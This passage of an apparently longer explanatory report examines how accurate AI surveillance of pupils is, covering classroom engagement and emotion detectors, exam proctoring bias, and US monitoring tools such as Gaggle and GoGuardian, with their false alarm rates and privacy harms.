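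Procurement documents are more useful, since a school has to list the functions it wants. Shanghai Huadong Model High School's *上海市华东模范中学深化数智化校园建设项目需求*, the specification for a digital campus, cites a 2023 ministry plan, so it dates from 2023 or later. It specifies software to manage class attendance and to attach academic "labels" to pupils so that teachers can tailor their lessons.

Shanghai Experimental School's *AI 助力拔尖创新人才早期识别与全程培育子系统建设项目* specifies a system for identifying future "top innovative talent" early. The system would detect each pupil's potential, then continuously monitor and assess it. The school says it also wants to develop pupils' character, including cooperation and a sense of mission.

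Two schools in one rich city do not represent a country with around 200 million pupils and students, but the documents suggest that some schools now want to judge pupils on much more than a single lesson. A pupil who sees a camera above the blackboard can decide to sit up straight, but it is much harder to know how to behave for a system that estimates potential from years of records, or to find out that it has made a mistake.

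## Tests of reading attention, emotion and cheating from faces and posture

Academic researchers build software much like that used with cameras in Chinese classrooms, and they publish its error rates. Most of these rates count how often the software disagrees with a person who watched the video, and that person could also misjudge what the pupil was thinking or feeling.

### How researchers build an engagement detector

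Researchers collect short video clips and ask people to label each one for engagement. They then train a model on some of the clips and count how often its labels match the human labels on clips not used in training.

DAiSEE, a public dataset used in many of these studies, contains 9,068 ten-second clips of young adults watching videos in front of a webcam. Ten crowd workers rated each clip from zero (very low engagement) to three (very high). Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model* that 94 percent of the clips were in the top two levels. One model they cite matched the crowd's rating 63.9 percent of the time. A program that rated every clip two would have matched it about half the time.

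Systems that count raised heads need simpler labels. Guo (2020), in *Detection of Head Raising Rate of Students in Classroom*, proposed using the heads-up rate to "quantify the classroom participation". Wang Huimin, Liu Hongtian and Zhang Jianwei (2025), in *一种头部姿态估计的课堂注意力参数分析方法* ("A head-pose method for analysing classroom attention"), built software that found heads with more than 95.6 percent accuracy and told gazing from non-gazing faces with 94.6 percent precision. The software combined the heads-up rate and a count of head movements into one number, the "attention K-value", which they say truly reflects students' attention.

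Both percentages are about heads, not attention.

### Can people see attention?

The labels are a worry because people cannot always read attention from a face. In *The Faces of Engagement*, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues (2014) found that observers agreed almost perfectly when they sorted clips into high and low engagement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). With four levels, kappa fell to 0.56.

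Unusually, the same study also compared the labels with learning. Observers' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with students' scores on a later test, about the same as the 0.44 for an earlier test. This is some of the best evidence that visible engagement is related to learning. But a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22 percent of the variation in scores, and students who find a task easy may also look more engaged.

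Observers can also agree with each other and all be wrong, and checking this requires asking the person in the video. For *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?*, Bosch and D'Mello used recordings of people who had reported when their minds wandered while they read on a computer. Nine untrained observers watched the ten seconds of video before each report. Given a pair of readers, only one of whom was mind-wandering, the observers' pooled judgments would identify the right one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A model trained on the readers' own reports did about as well, at 60 percent, and combining the model with the observers' judgments gave 64 percent.

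Bosch and D'Mello also ran one of the few tests in schools. They asked 135 high-school students about mind wandering while the students learned biology from a tutoring program, and used software to try to detect it from head position and facial movements. The software got roughly a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect detection. People don't always notice or admit that their minds have wandered, but self-reports are still a much more direct measure of mind wandering than a stranger's impression.

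These results allow a rough estimate of accuracy for the earlier example of a vendor whose software matches observers 95 percent of the time. If the observers judge a pupil's attention correctly 60 percent of the time, and the software matches them equally often whether they are right or wrong, the software is right 59 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40).

Most researchers don't collect students' assessments of their own attention, and some who have them don't use them. DIPSER, a dataset recorded during ordinary teaching, includes both students' self-assessments and experts' ratings. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained and tested their model on the average of the experts' ratings and excluded the self-assessments.

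### The dispute over facial expressions

Some classroom systems, such as the one at Hangzhou No. 11, also label pupils' emotions. European Union law now bans this in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The main scientific objection comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the evidence for the common view that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad.

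In their review, Barrett and her colleagues found that people often don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion. When the review came out, Barrett said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are not angry, such as when they concentrate, hear a bad pun or have a stomach ache. The evidence that people around the world read faces the same way is much weaker than textbooks suggest. Viewers agree strongly about which emotion a face shows when they pick from a short list, but less when they use their own words.

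A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found lower rates. People feeling an emotion showed the full expected expression about 13 percent of the time, and a full or partial one about 23 percent of the time.

Because pupils are rarely angry, software that labels every scowl "angry" can be wrong most of the time, even if it detects scowls perfectly. Suppose a girl is angry for 2 percent of her lessons, and scowls for 30 percent of that time and 5 percent of the rest, mostly over hard sums. Only about 11 percent of her scowling then comes from anger, so the software mislabels the other 89 percent.

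In a 2023 defence of expression reading, Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied to Durán and Fernández-Dols that the link between emotions and their predicted expressions is reliable, though far from universal. This is a fair point, because a clue that is right more often than chance can be useful to a psychologist who averages over hundreds of people. But it doesn't help much in judging one pupil at a given moment.

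*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to analyse which expressions appeared on occasions such as weddings, sports events and fireworks, in six million online videos from 144 countries. About 70 percent of the pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so the study links expressions to occasions without showing what feelings went with them.

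Both sides agree that context helps. In experiments by Aviezer and colleagues, viewers who saw a disgusted face on the body of a person raising a fist mostly took the face for an angry one. This suggests using a system that considers the situation along with the face, and the obvious candidates are language-and-vision models, which take in both text and images. Fragkiadakis and colleagues cite recent work in which such models did well on basic emotions but badly on engagement and on emotions related to studying, such as boredom or confusion.

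Even a correct emotion label would give a teacher little information about learning. Pupils may be confused just before they understand something, or happy because they have read a joke.

### Real classrooms in 2025 and 2026

In *Context Matters* (2026), Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues filmed 11 college students through three half-hour engineering lectures with a wall-mounted camera. They cut the film into 455 two-minute clips, each showing one student. Experts in psychology and education labelled 400 clips engaged and 55 disengaged.

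Their system works in stages:

- A language-and-vision model looks at three seconds of video at a time and picks one of 13 actions, such as writing, listening, yawning, playing with a phone or looking to the side.
- Software joins these into a timeline for the student and another showing what most classmates were doing.
- A language model, Gemma 2, reads both timelines and decides whether the student was engaged.

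In this scheme, engagement depends on the order of a student's actions. A student who takes notes and then spends 25 seconds on a phone may count as engaged, while one who keeps switching between the two does not. Earlier systems only added up the time spent on each action, so they could not distinguish these cases. When the system took order into account, it found 53 percent of disengaged clips, up from 35 percent.

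The system uses the classmates' timeline because talking to a neighbour can be a sign of disengagement in a lecture but not in a group exercise. The timeline helped less than the paper's title suggests. With it, 52 percent of the clips that the system called disengaged had that label, against 44 percent without it. But the system also found fewer of the disengaged students, 53 percent instead of 62, so the change was mostly that it labelled fewer clips as disengaged. In the paper's own illustration, the system marks a student as disengaged for typing steadily on a laptop when those nearby are not taking notes. That student could be on social media, or could be the only one in the row taking notes.

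Overall, the system classified 88 percent of clips correctly. A program that labelled every student engaged would have matched that, since 400 of the 455 clips had that label. On the measure Abdelkawy and colleagues prefer, which gives more credit for finding both engaged and disengaged students, their system scored 88 percent and that program would score about 82.

They then tried the system on eight students in a different course, where the experts had labelled many more clips disengaged.

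| | Original course | Different course |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute clips | 455 | 113 |
| Clips the experts called disengaged | 55 (12 percent) | 40 (35 percent) |
| Share of those that the system found | 53 percent | 65 percent |
| Share of engaged clips wrongly flagged | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| Precision | 52 percent | 84 percent |

Precision is much higher in the different course, but the false positive rate is the same. Most of the improvement comes from disengaged clips being more common there. If the system had found only 53 percent of the disengaged clips there too, its precision would still have been about 81 percent. An attention flag is therefore least reliable in classes where most students are paying attention.

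Some papers report much higher figures. The model in Chowdhury and Chowdhury's *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) sorted ten-second clips of student groups into high, medium and low engagement with 96 percent accuracy. It tracks how each student moves, gives more weight to the students whose movement is most informative, and combines the result with a view of the whole scene. They state that the labels describe behaviour an observer could see, so a group can count as highly engaged for keeping its eyes on the task and joining in.

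There are also two reasons to expect less than 96 percent in a new school. First, the clips come from only 21 sessions, filmed from three angles. Chowdhury and Chowdhury split them so that each part had the same mix of engagement levels, but that alone does not prevent the model from being trained on one view of a group and tested on another view of the same group. Second, some low-engagement clips originally ran at as few as two frames per second, while every high-engagement clip ran at 22 or more. The researchers brought all clips to 30 frames per second, partly by duplicating frames, which can make a slow clip stutter. A model that uses motion might learn to treat the stutter as a sign of low engagement.

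Fragkiadakis and colleagues tested whether body signals improve estimates of attention made from the face. The DIPSER dataset covers 57 people in nine kinds of lesson, from lectures to building robots, with smartwatches recording heart rate and movement. Experts rated each person's attention every second from 1 to 5. The best model, which used both the camera and the watch, was off by 0.28 points on average. This was only slightly better than the camera alone, a small gain for putting a heart-rate sensor on every pupil.

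*Artificial intelligence in classroom management* (2025), a review by Fütterer, Goldberg and colleagues, helps explain why so few studies test whether students who look engaged are paying attention. Of the 104 studies it covers, researchers from science and engineering departments led 80 percent and education researchers led 9 percent. Most treated the software as a cheaper substitute for a human coder, so matching the coder counted as success. In one exception, human ratings of students' visible behaviour predicted their knowledge test results better than the software's ratings did, although the software improved when it also took account of what neighbouring students were doing.

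### Bias by sex, skin tone and ethnicity

Thiering and colleagues found that crowd workers rated the women in the DAiSEE dataset as more engaged than the men. The most common rating was "very high" for women and "high" for men. A model trained on these labels learns the same pattern. The model in the study appeared to use different parts of men's and women's faces to make its predictions.

The crowd workers may have been biased, or the women may have been paying more attention. Thiering and colleagues accept that they may never know which, because nobody has tested whether people can judge these clips correctly. They decided that a good model should give men and women the same distribution of scores, and changed the training to discourage the model from using features that reveal a person's sex. The correlation between the men's and women's distributions rose from 0.897 to 0.999.

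That makes the scores equal but not necessarily accurate. If the women really were more engaged, the correction hides the difference. If the crowd was biased, the correction helps the men as a group but doesn't fix the crowd's misreading of a quiet, attentive man. Thiering and colleagues warn that teachers could become frustrated with classes whose pupils the software wrongly scores low, and could neglect those it wrongly scores high.

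Such corrections may not generalise, either. Fragkiadakis and colleagues penalised their model during training whenever its errors differed between men and women or between age groups. The gaps shrank on the data they used to tune the model, but not consistently on new students.

The researchers could not test fairness across ethnic groups because software had classed about 95 percent of the participants as white. The fairness test also relied on the software's guesses of participants' sex and age from their faces.

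The clearest evidence on race comes from outside education. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran official photos of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition programs. Face++, a Chinese product, rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous. Microsoft withdrew its emotion feature in 2022. No comparable test appears to exist for the systems that Chinese schools bought, so how they rate children with darker skin is unknown.

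### Two figures from China's debate

Two error rates circulated as the row over Nanjing University's heads-up rate spread in November 2026. Guangming Daily repeated both in *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* ("What yardstick does the evaluation of university classes need?", 2026). According to the newspaper, an article from China Education Online had cited a systematic review of 104 studies from 2000 to 2022, in which face and behaviour recognition supposedly had an average false detection rate of up to 41.5 percent in real classrooms with changing light and many people. The newspaper also reported that software in one university's own test had misjudged about 12 percent of cases, mostly by marking students who were taking notes as inattentive.

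The review is almost certainly the one by Fütterer and colleagues, which matches the number of studies and the years. But the 41.5 percent does not appear in its main text. Fütterer and colleagues write that they "cannot systematically state how well the AI/ML algorithms work" across studies, which conflicts with reporting a pooled error rate. The wording is also odd because it presents the figure as both an average and a maximum ("up to").

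Errors of that size do happen. In one study in the review, software that takes attendance by recognising faces was 97.1 percent accurate with an iPhone 7 and 51.2 percent accurate with a low-resolution webcam. The true average across classrooms could be better or worse than 41.5 percent, and because researchers prefer to publish successes, the published studies probably overstate the software's accuracy. Critics of the cameras have plenty of better evidence and should stop using this figure until its source is found.

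The 12 percent is harder to check, since Guangming Daily does not name the university or describe the test. The figure is plausible, but its meaning depends on which students it counts. In a lecture with 100 students, the software might mark 20 as inattentive because their heads are down. If it misjudged 12 percent of all the students, or 12 people, and most of them were taking notes, then about half of the 20 were working. If it misjudged 12 percent of the 20, only two or three were working.

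The figure is also probably too low as an estimate of errors about attention. The testers evidently noticed students who looked inattentive but were writing. A student who looked at the screen while thinking about something else would seem attentive to the software and to anyone checking it, unless the checker asked the student.

### Exam proctoring, where the truth can be known

Cheating is easier to study than attention, because a researcher can decide in advance who will cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Proctorio monitors students by webcam during an online exam, records their screens and flags behaviour it rates as suspicious. Thirty computer science students took a test under it. The researchers told six to cheat in various ways and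 five others to act nervously but answer honestly.

Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated. A person who independently checked the recordings caught one. Bergmans and colleagues estimated the software's sensitivity as "very close to zero" and compared Proctorio to a placebo because most of the students believed it would deter cheating.

With only six cheats, the trial can't rule out a detection rate of around 39 percent, because software that good would still miss all six about one time in 20. It does rule out software anywhere near reliable enough to justify accusing someone. Computer science students also know more ways round such software than most people do, but students who cheat in a real exam have time to plan and a strong reason not to be caught.

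Other studies have looked at which students the software flags. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined exam records of 357 students at an American university that used a rival product. The software was significantly more likely to mark students with darker skin as needing an instructor's review, and women with the darkest skin were the most likely to be marked. The study didn't include students told to cheat, so it can't give a false positive rate for each group. But there is no good reason to think that skin tone predicts cheating, and the known weakness of face detection on darker skin would explain the pattern.

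In 2021, Lucy Satheesan, an independent researcher, found that Proctorio's code used a publicly available set of face detection models, and tested those models on a large collection of photos. The models found no face in 57 percent of the photos of Black people and 40 percent of the photos of white people. The photos weren't webcam recordings of exams, so the rates in use would differ. A student whose face the software cannot find may struggle to start the exam.

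Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, said she had to shine a lamp on her face to take exams under Proctorio. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. The university then produced log data from her exams, and in October 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not put her at a disadvantage, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint. A general tendency in the software doesn't establish what happened to one person, and Pocornie could not have established it either way herself because the university had the logs.

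All the participants in these proctoring studies were adults, as were the readers whom Bosch and D'Mello's observers watched, the college students in the engineering lectures and the basketball players. No trial has tested proctoring software on schoolchildren assigned either to cheat or to work honestly. Children fidget more and sit lower in the camera frame, so results from adults are more likely to overstate the software's accuracy than to understate it.

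### What better models could fix

Some of these errors can be fixed. The attendance software that failed with a cheap webcam would probably have worked with a better camera. Xu Gaoming, who studies higher education at Changzhou University, told Guangming Daily that students in the back rows take up few pixels in a wide-angle picture, and that changing light and obstructions make things worse. A school with enough money can solve these problems. More varied training photos can also improve the detection of darker faces.

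Better models should help too. Software by Abdelkawy and colleagues correctly identified students' actions in 97.9 percent of clips acted out by volunteers, but in only 67 percent of footage from real lectures, where people overlap and reading looks much like looking down. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2025, scored 69.8 percent. The best models are now much better than both, and the gap between acted clips and real lectures will probably close.

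Abdelkawy and colleagues also tested the language model with the experts' own labels for each student's actions in place of the software's guesses. In the original course, the share of disengagement flags that were correct rose from 52 to 67 percent, and the share of disengaged students found rose from 53 to 69 percent.

The researchers give reasons for the remaining errors. Some students were doodling on their tablets, which the experts counted as disengaged, but the list of actions included only "writing" for this. A more detailed list would fix that. Other students sat as if listening while they daydreamed, and the annotators sometimes recorded them as listening. Students at the edge of the room could face forward without attending to the lecturer. A list of visible actions can't distinguish these students from attentive ones, and the experts' labels were also judgments from video.

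A model that took account of what was happening in the lesson would avoid some further mistakes. Liu Hong, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out in *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？* ("What can the 'heads-up rate' in university classes show?", 2026) that students look at the lecturer while a concept is being explained, at the page when they analyse a text and at each other in a discussion. Liu also notes that some students nod along and then find that they cannot do the exercise alone. Those students may have paid full attention, and the only way to discover the problem is to give them the exercise.

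A face may show more about attention than people can see. The Bosch and D'Mello model learned from readers' own reports rather than observers' labels, so human judgment did not limit it, and combining it with observers worked better than either alone. A much stronger model trained on far more such reports might do considerably better than 60 percent. Anyone who wants to sell attention scores could test this and also compare the scores with test results. Fütterer and colleagues write that researchers need good evidence that attention trackers beat teachers' evaluations or students' self-reports, which is a reasonable standard.

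Even an excellent model would be measuring people who know it is there and may act differently as a result. Han Yanyan, who teaches at a university in southern China, described her first lesson in a room with the new system to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, in *高校“抬头率”争议背后* ("Behind the dispute over universities' 'heads-up rate'", 2026). She had planned to use the short online dramas that her students love, which usually get them to look up, but when she saw the cameras she kept to the textbook in case the software judged that she had gone off topic. Since learning about the heads-up rate, she has repeatedly interrupted her lessons to tell students to look at her.

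## US monitoring software: how alerts are made and how often they are right

Software that reads what pupils write starts with much better evidence than a classroom camera does, because a written statement that a pupil wants to die is more explicit than a lowered head. Gaggle, one of the largest US sellers of student monitoring software, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation.

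### One sentence through Gaggle

Suppose a pupil types into a shared school document that she will "jump off the roof" if she hears one more complaint about algebra homework. Gaggle uses a similar remark to explain why it employs people as well as software.

In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) described how it receives pupils' writing through a connection to the school's accounts that the district has authorised. The company collects school email, documents, chats and calendar entries day and night, on any device where the pupil is logged into a school account. Since December 2023 it has also offered to monitor web searches, although its website still gives parents contradictory answers about whether it monitors web browsers.

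Software then checks the text against a list of keywords and runs it through a machine-learning model, which estimates how closely it resembles items that Gaggle's reviewers have marked as concerning. A mention of jumping off a roof would probably count as concerning. In 2021 Gaggle trained each new model on about 45 million labelled items and tested it on 25 million more. Its own staff had labelled both sets, so the test measured how often the model agreed with them. As with the engagement detectors, if most reviewers made the same mistake, the test would treat it as a correct answer.

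Next, a person reads the sentence and the text around it. Mark Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former reviewers for *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, an investigation published by the education news site The 74. Most people at this stage were contractors, as many as 600 at a time, who earned $10 an hour and had trained with a slideshow and an online quiz. They felt pressure to get through 300 items an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. Gaggle's spokeswoman replied that this first pass "doesn't really need training", because reviewers forward anything doubtful. That is a fair answer for the algebra joke, which takes a few seconds to dismiss, but it is less convincing for a long, emotional conversation between two friends. One contractor said he didn't have time to read those properly.

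If the first reviewer is worried, a second reviewer, a Gaggle employee, reads more of the context and decides how urgent it is. *Beyond the Classroom*, published by a Northwestern University law journal, lists three levels: "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations". Gaggle emails the school district about questionable content and phones about a possible student situation, which means an imminent threat. Gaggle gives "I plan on ending it all tonight after my family is asleep" as an example of a message that should reach that level, unlike the algebra joke.

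If a child's life seems to be in danger and nobody at the district answers after three attempts, Gaggle asks the police to visit the child. Gaggle says in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that this happens in "very, very rare instances", about 0.41 percent of incidents. The company passed 360,391 incidents to districts in the 2020–21 school year. If the same percentage applied that year, Gaggle called the police nearly 1,500 times, or about four times a day. Schools that answer the phone can also call the police themselves.

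### A year of Gaggle's figures

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives these figures for the 2024–25 school year:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items a person reviewed | 8.7 million | 0.13 percent, or 1 in 790 |
| Incidents passed to districts | 482,203 | 5.5 percent, or 1 in 18 |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6 percent, or 1 in 18 |

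Without human reviewers, districts would have received 18 times as many alerts. Former reviewers told Keierleber that the software regularly flagged essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and one estimated that 99 percent of what he saw was harmless, including pictures of sunsets.

The software seems to have become more selective since then. Gaggle's reviewers spent more than 357,000 hours on content in 2020–21, according to *Suicide & Self-Harm* (Railton, 2021), a post on the company's blog. That is about one hour for each incident they passed on. If they reviewed 300 items an hour, about one item in 300 led to an alert; if they reviewed 100 an hour, about one in 100 did. By 2024–25, one reviewed item in 18 led to an alert. Gaggle may have built a better model, or it may have set a stricter threshold, which would also leave more cries for help unread. The published totals fit either explanation.

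They also don't show how many alerts were right. An incident is an item that Gaggle's reviewers found worrying, and usually only the school can find out whether the pupil was in danger. Gaggle told the senators that schools "do not share back" any information about specific pupils, so the company can't calculate what share of its alerts are right.

Monitoring software can correctly detect that a pupil has written about suicide but miss the context. Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a 14-year-old in Minneapolis, used a class assignment to write about an earlier suicide attempt and how music had helped him cope after he left hospital. Gaggle flagged the essay to a counsellor. The alert would count as correct in Gaggle's statistics because the essay discussed suicide, but its subject was his recovery. He called the alert a violation of his privacy, though a careful counsellor might still want to check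 on a pupil with that history.

The number of pupils Gaggle misses is just as uncertain, but Gaggle reports that web monitoring has uncovered 7,528 suicide-related emergencies in nearly 500 districts that it would not otherwise have detected. By that count, Gaggle was missing thousands of emergencies a year before December 2023, and it presumably still misses similar ones in the 1,000 or so districts without web monitoring.

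Reviewers can also dismiss something serious. Molly McElligott, a former employee on Gaggle's safety team, told Keierleber that she had raised an alarm about messages with clear plans to meet for sex, which made her think of trafficking or child abuse. Her managers said it was less serious than she thought.

By a rough calculation, about 78,000 of Gaggle's pupils attempt suicide each year. This assumes that 45 percent of its pupils are aged 12 to 17 and that 2.9 percent of them attempt suicide in a year, as in SAMHSA's national survey. Gaggle's *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students* shows that 44 percent of its most urgent alerts from 2018 to 2023 concerned suicide or self-harm. At that rate, about 12,000 of its 26,855 emergency calls in 2024–25 were about suicide or self-harm. Even if each of those calls had been about a different teenager who would otherwise have made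 an attempt, Gaggle would have phoned about only 15 percent of the 78,000. Its emailed alerts may have covered many of the others, but the system does not cover a teenager who confides in a friend on her own phone.

### What the Vancouver records held

The most detailed public view of Gaggle's alerts came from an accidental disclosure by the school district in Vancouver, Washington. Reporters asked what kind of content the software flagged, and officials sent them links to Gaggle's screenshots without realising that the screenshots had no password protection. The reporters could read almost 3,500 documents with pupils' names on them.

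Pupils had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and bullying. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her. In all, the software had flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for violent threats. Bryan and Lurye write that many of the alerts were serious and many others were false alarms, such as an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. They do not say what share were false. One counsellor in the district said that staff contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. That one person's recollection is the closest thing to a precision figure in the whole record.

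The software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10 percent of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, it was about one in four. Pupils there may well have more troubles than others, but a school full of young writers also produces many stories and poems about dark subjects, which the software would flag whether or not the writers were in danger. One pupil, Bryn Foster, ended up in the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much".

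Staff didn't regard false alarms as wasted effort. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at another school in the district, said an alert let her meet a pupil she might not have met otherwise. A wrong flag should end this way, with the pupil having only an awkward ten-minute conversation.

Each alert creates a record, which a friendly conversation doesn't remove. Gaggle keeps records of incidents until the pupil leaves the district, the district asks for deletion or the contract ends, so a misread story can stay on file for years. At least six pupils in the released documents had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. The alerts potentially outed them to school staff, and the leak then exposed them to reporters. Gaggle has since changed its system so that after 72 hours only people with an account can open a screenshot. It leaves the links open until then so that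 staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly.

Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three years, or about $5 per pupil per year. Bryan and Lurye point out that the same money would pay for roughly one more counsellor. At the recommended ratio, that counsellor could look after 250 of the district's roughly 22,000 pupils, while the software covers everybody with a school account. Gaggle therefore looks like good value, as long as the existing counsellors have time to act on its alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at RAND, a US research organisation, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

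### GoGuardian: flags for web pages

GoGuardian, a Los Angeles company, started by making filters to keep pupils away from pornography. According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), it began looking for signs of self-harm after a pupil at a school testing its software died by suicide and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. Keyword matching produced thousands of unnecessary alerts, so in 2018 the company added AI.

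Three of its features work quite differently:

- **Flagged Activity** compares the source code of every page a pupil visits with a list of words. A match creates a flag, even if the word never appears on the screen.
- **Smart Alerts** come from an algorithm that reads the page's text and sends an alert when it is at least 50 percent confident that the page is explicit.
- **Beacon**, a separate product, looks for signs of suicide or self-harm across searches, email, social media and other browsing. It sorts alerts into types that include "Suicide Research", "Help & Support" and "Active Planning".

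In *GoGuardian*, a study for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Maass, Barnett and Kelley used public records laws to find out what these features flag. They asked 27 districts for data from 2020 onwards. Eight supplied it and two more sent partial records. The company GoGuardian then told them it had revised its word list, so they asked the eight again and received three full datasets from early 2023, two from Texas and one from California.

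In California's Imperial district, which has about 4,400 pupils, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 page visits in six days. Most involved games, music and videos. The flags also included 44 visits to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's website, 46 visits to a site for finding rhymes and 41 searches for jobs. Just over 100 searches were overtly about drugs, including some about the dangers of marijuana. The only direct reference to suicide was the title of a rap song.

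Most of these errors happened because the software did not take a word's context into account. In one Texas district it flagged more than 900 visits for the word "colon", including visits to pages about punctuation, anatomy and Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Colón. It flagged the US Constitution on the National Archives website because the page's code contained two book titles, one with the word "bloody" and one with "Nazi". It also flagged a website's photos of honour-roll pupils from kindergarten to fourth grade because spammers had left 521 links in the comments.

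Smart Alerts are supposed to fix this. If the algorithm's confidence were the probability it appears to be, at least half of the alerts would be correct. But Maass and colleagues found only two alerts for actually explicit content among several dozen from the Alvord district in Texas. Others were for an on-screen calculator and a search for how to stop thumb-sucking. When one pupil searched for "am I gay test" before school and opened an online quiz, the software issued an alert for explicit content.

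Beacon did much better. Union County in Florida supplied about two dozen alerts, and most were for plainly suicidal searches. The mistakes included an alert about a pupil who had used a crossword solver to find another word for a Western necktie. Beacon also labelled every one of the county's alerts "Active Planning", so staff could not use its finer categories to tell them apart. Even so, the sample suggests that well over half of Beacon's alerts were correct, at least in the sense that the words were about suicide. Maass and colleagues attribute this to the specific, clear terms that people tend to use when they search for ways to die. Words such as "sex" and "Nazi", by contrast, appear on millions of harmless pages.

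The study has limits. EFF campaigns against this kind of software, and most of the districts it asked sent nothing, so those that did may not be typical. The data are more than three years old. GoGuardian had removed its foreign-language and LGBTQ terms by early 2023, and the second round showed far fewer errors from foreign slang. Maass and colleagues call most of the flagged sites unobjectionable, but they didn't publish a systematic count. The data also don't show which dangerous pages the software let through, so nobody can calculate its miss rate.

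Of the 43 individual Spotify songs that GoGuardian flagged in Imperial over 30 days, 85 percent were by Black artists, usually flagged for a slur or a swear word in the lyrics. This is one of the researchers' strongest claims, but they do not compare the figure with Black artists' share of all the songs the pupils played. Without that comparison, it does not show that the software treats Black artists' songs more harshly than others. If hip-hop made up most of the listening, 85 percent might be close to what a random selection would give.

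The high volume is partly a design choice. GoGuardian told senators that its main product generated 44 million alerts in 2020, or about 4.6 per pupil, and that roughly 10 percent were for self-harm. The company acknowledges in its user guide that the flags create "innocuous noise". A large district may get 50,000 flags a day, more than any staff could read, so a serious one can easily go unnoticed.

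### Bark, Securly, Lightspeed and the scoring of individual pupils

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies in the first half of 2024. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, wherever they were. The five best-known companies differ in ways that affect how an alert reaches a child:

| Company | People review alerts | Score for each pupil | Platform for parents | May contact police itself |
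|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaggle | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GoGuardian | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lightspeed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Securly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" in the table means only that the website didn't advertise the feature. The study lists Gaggle as having no human reviewers, but the company and the former reviewers Keierleber interviewed say it does have them, so the table corrects that entry. Securly also offers a feature that detects harassing messages as a pupil types them and prompts the pupil to think again before sending. This seems a good idea, since the pupil gets a chance to do better and no adult has to hear about it.

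Bark, Securly and two smaller companies, Ativion and Linewize, give individual pupils a "wellness" or "risk" score, which administrators can view by pupil, class, grade or school. A counsellor can read a flagged sentence and see that it was a joke, but a score built up from many flags gives her no text to check, so a teenager who writes horror stories might have a high score for months. O'Daffer and colleagues found that the companies reveal little about how their algorithms work.

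The best support for this kind of score comes from *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and employees of Bark. It compared 227 pupils who had set off a severe alert for suicide or self-harm with 1,135 others at the same schools who had not, using each pupil's earlier alerts for eight kinds of content, such as cyberbullying, profanity and depression. Pupils with alerts for five or more kinds had about 79 times the odds of a later severe alert, compared with those who had none.

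That is a very strong association, but Bark's models produced both the earlier alerts and the later one. A pupil who writes about her feelings in a school account gives all of these models more to detect than an equally unhappy pupil who does not. The researchers adjusted for how much each pupil did online, but not for how personal it was. They had no hospital records, so they could not tell which pupils went on to harm themselves. Reviewers did confirm each severe alert, which rules out the most obvious errors.

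The study also reports that Bark's classifications are more than 90 percent accurate for all alerts and more than 95 percent accurate for severe ones. These figures measure how well the software classifies text, not how many of its alerts for a rare problem are right.

Bark covered more than 5 million children, and Sumner and colleagues found 227 severe alerts in ten months. Gaggle covered 5.2 million the following year and made 8,715 emergency calls about suicide and self-harm. Unless Sumner and colleagues studied only a fraction of Bark's pupils, the two companies must define an emergency very differently, so the same message could lead to a phone call in one district but not in another.

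### The claim of 1,088 lives saved

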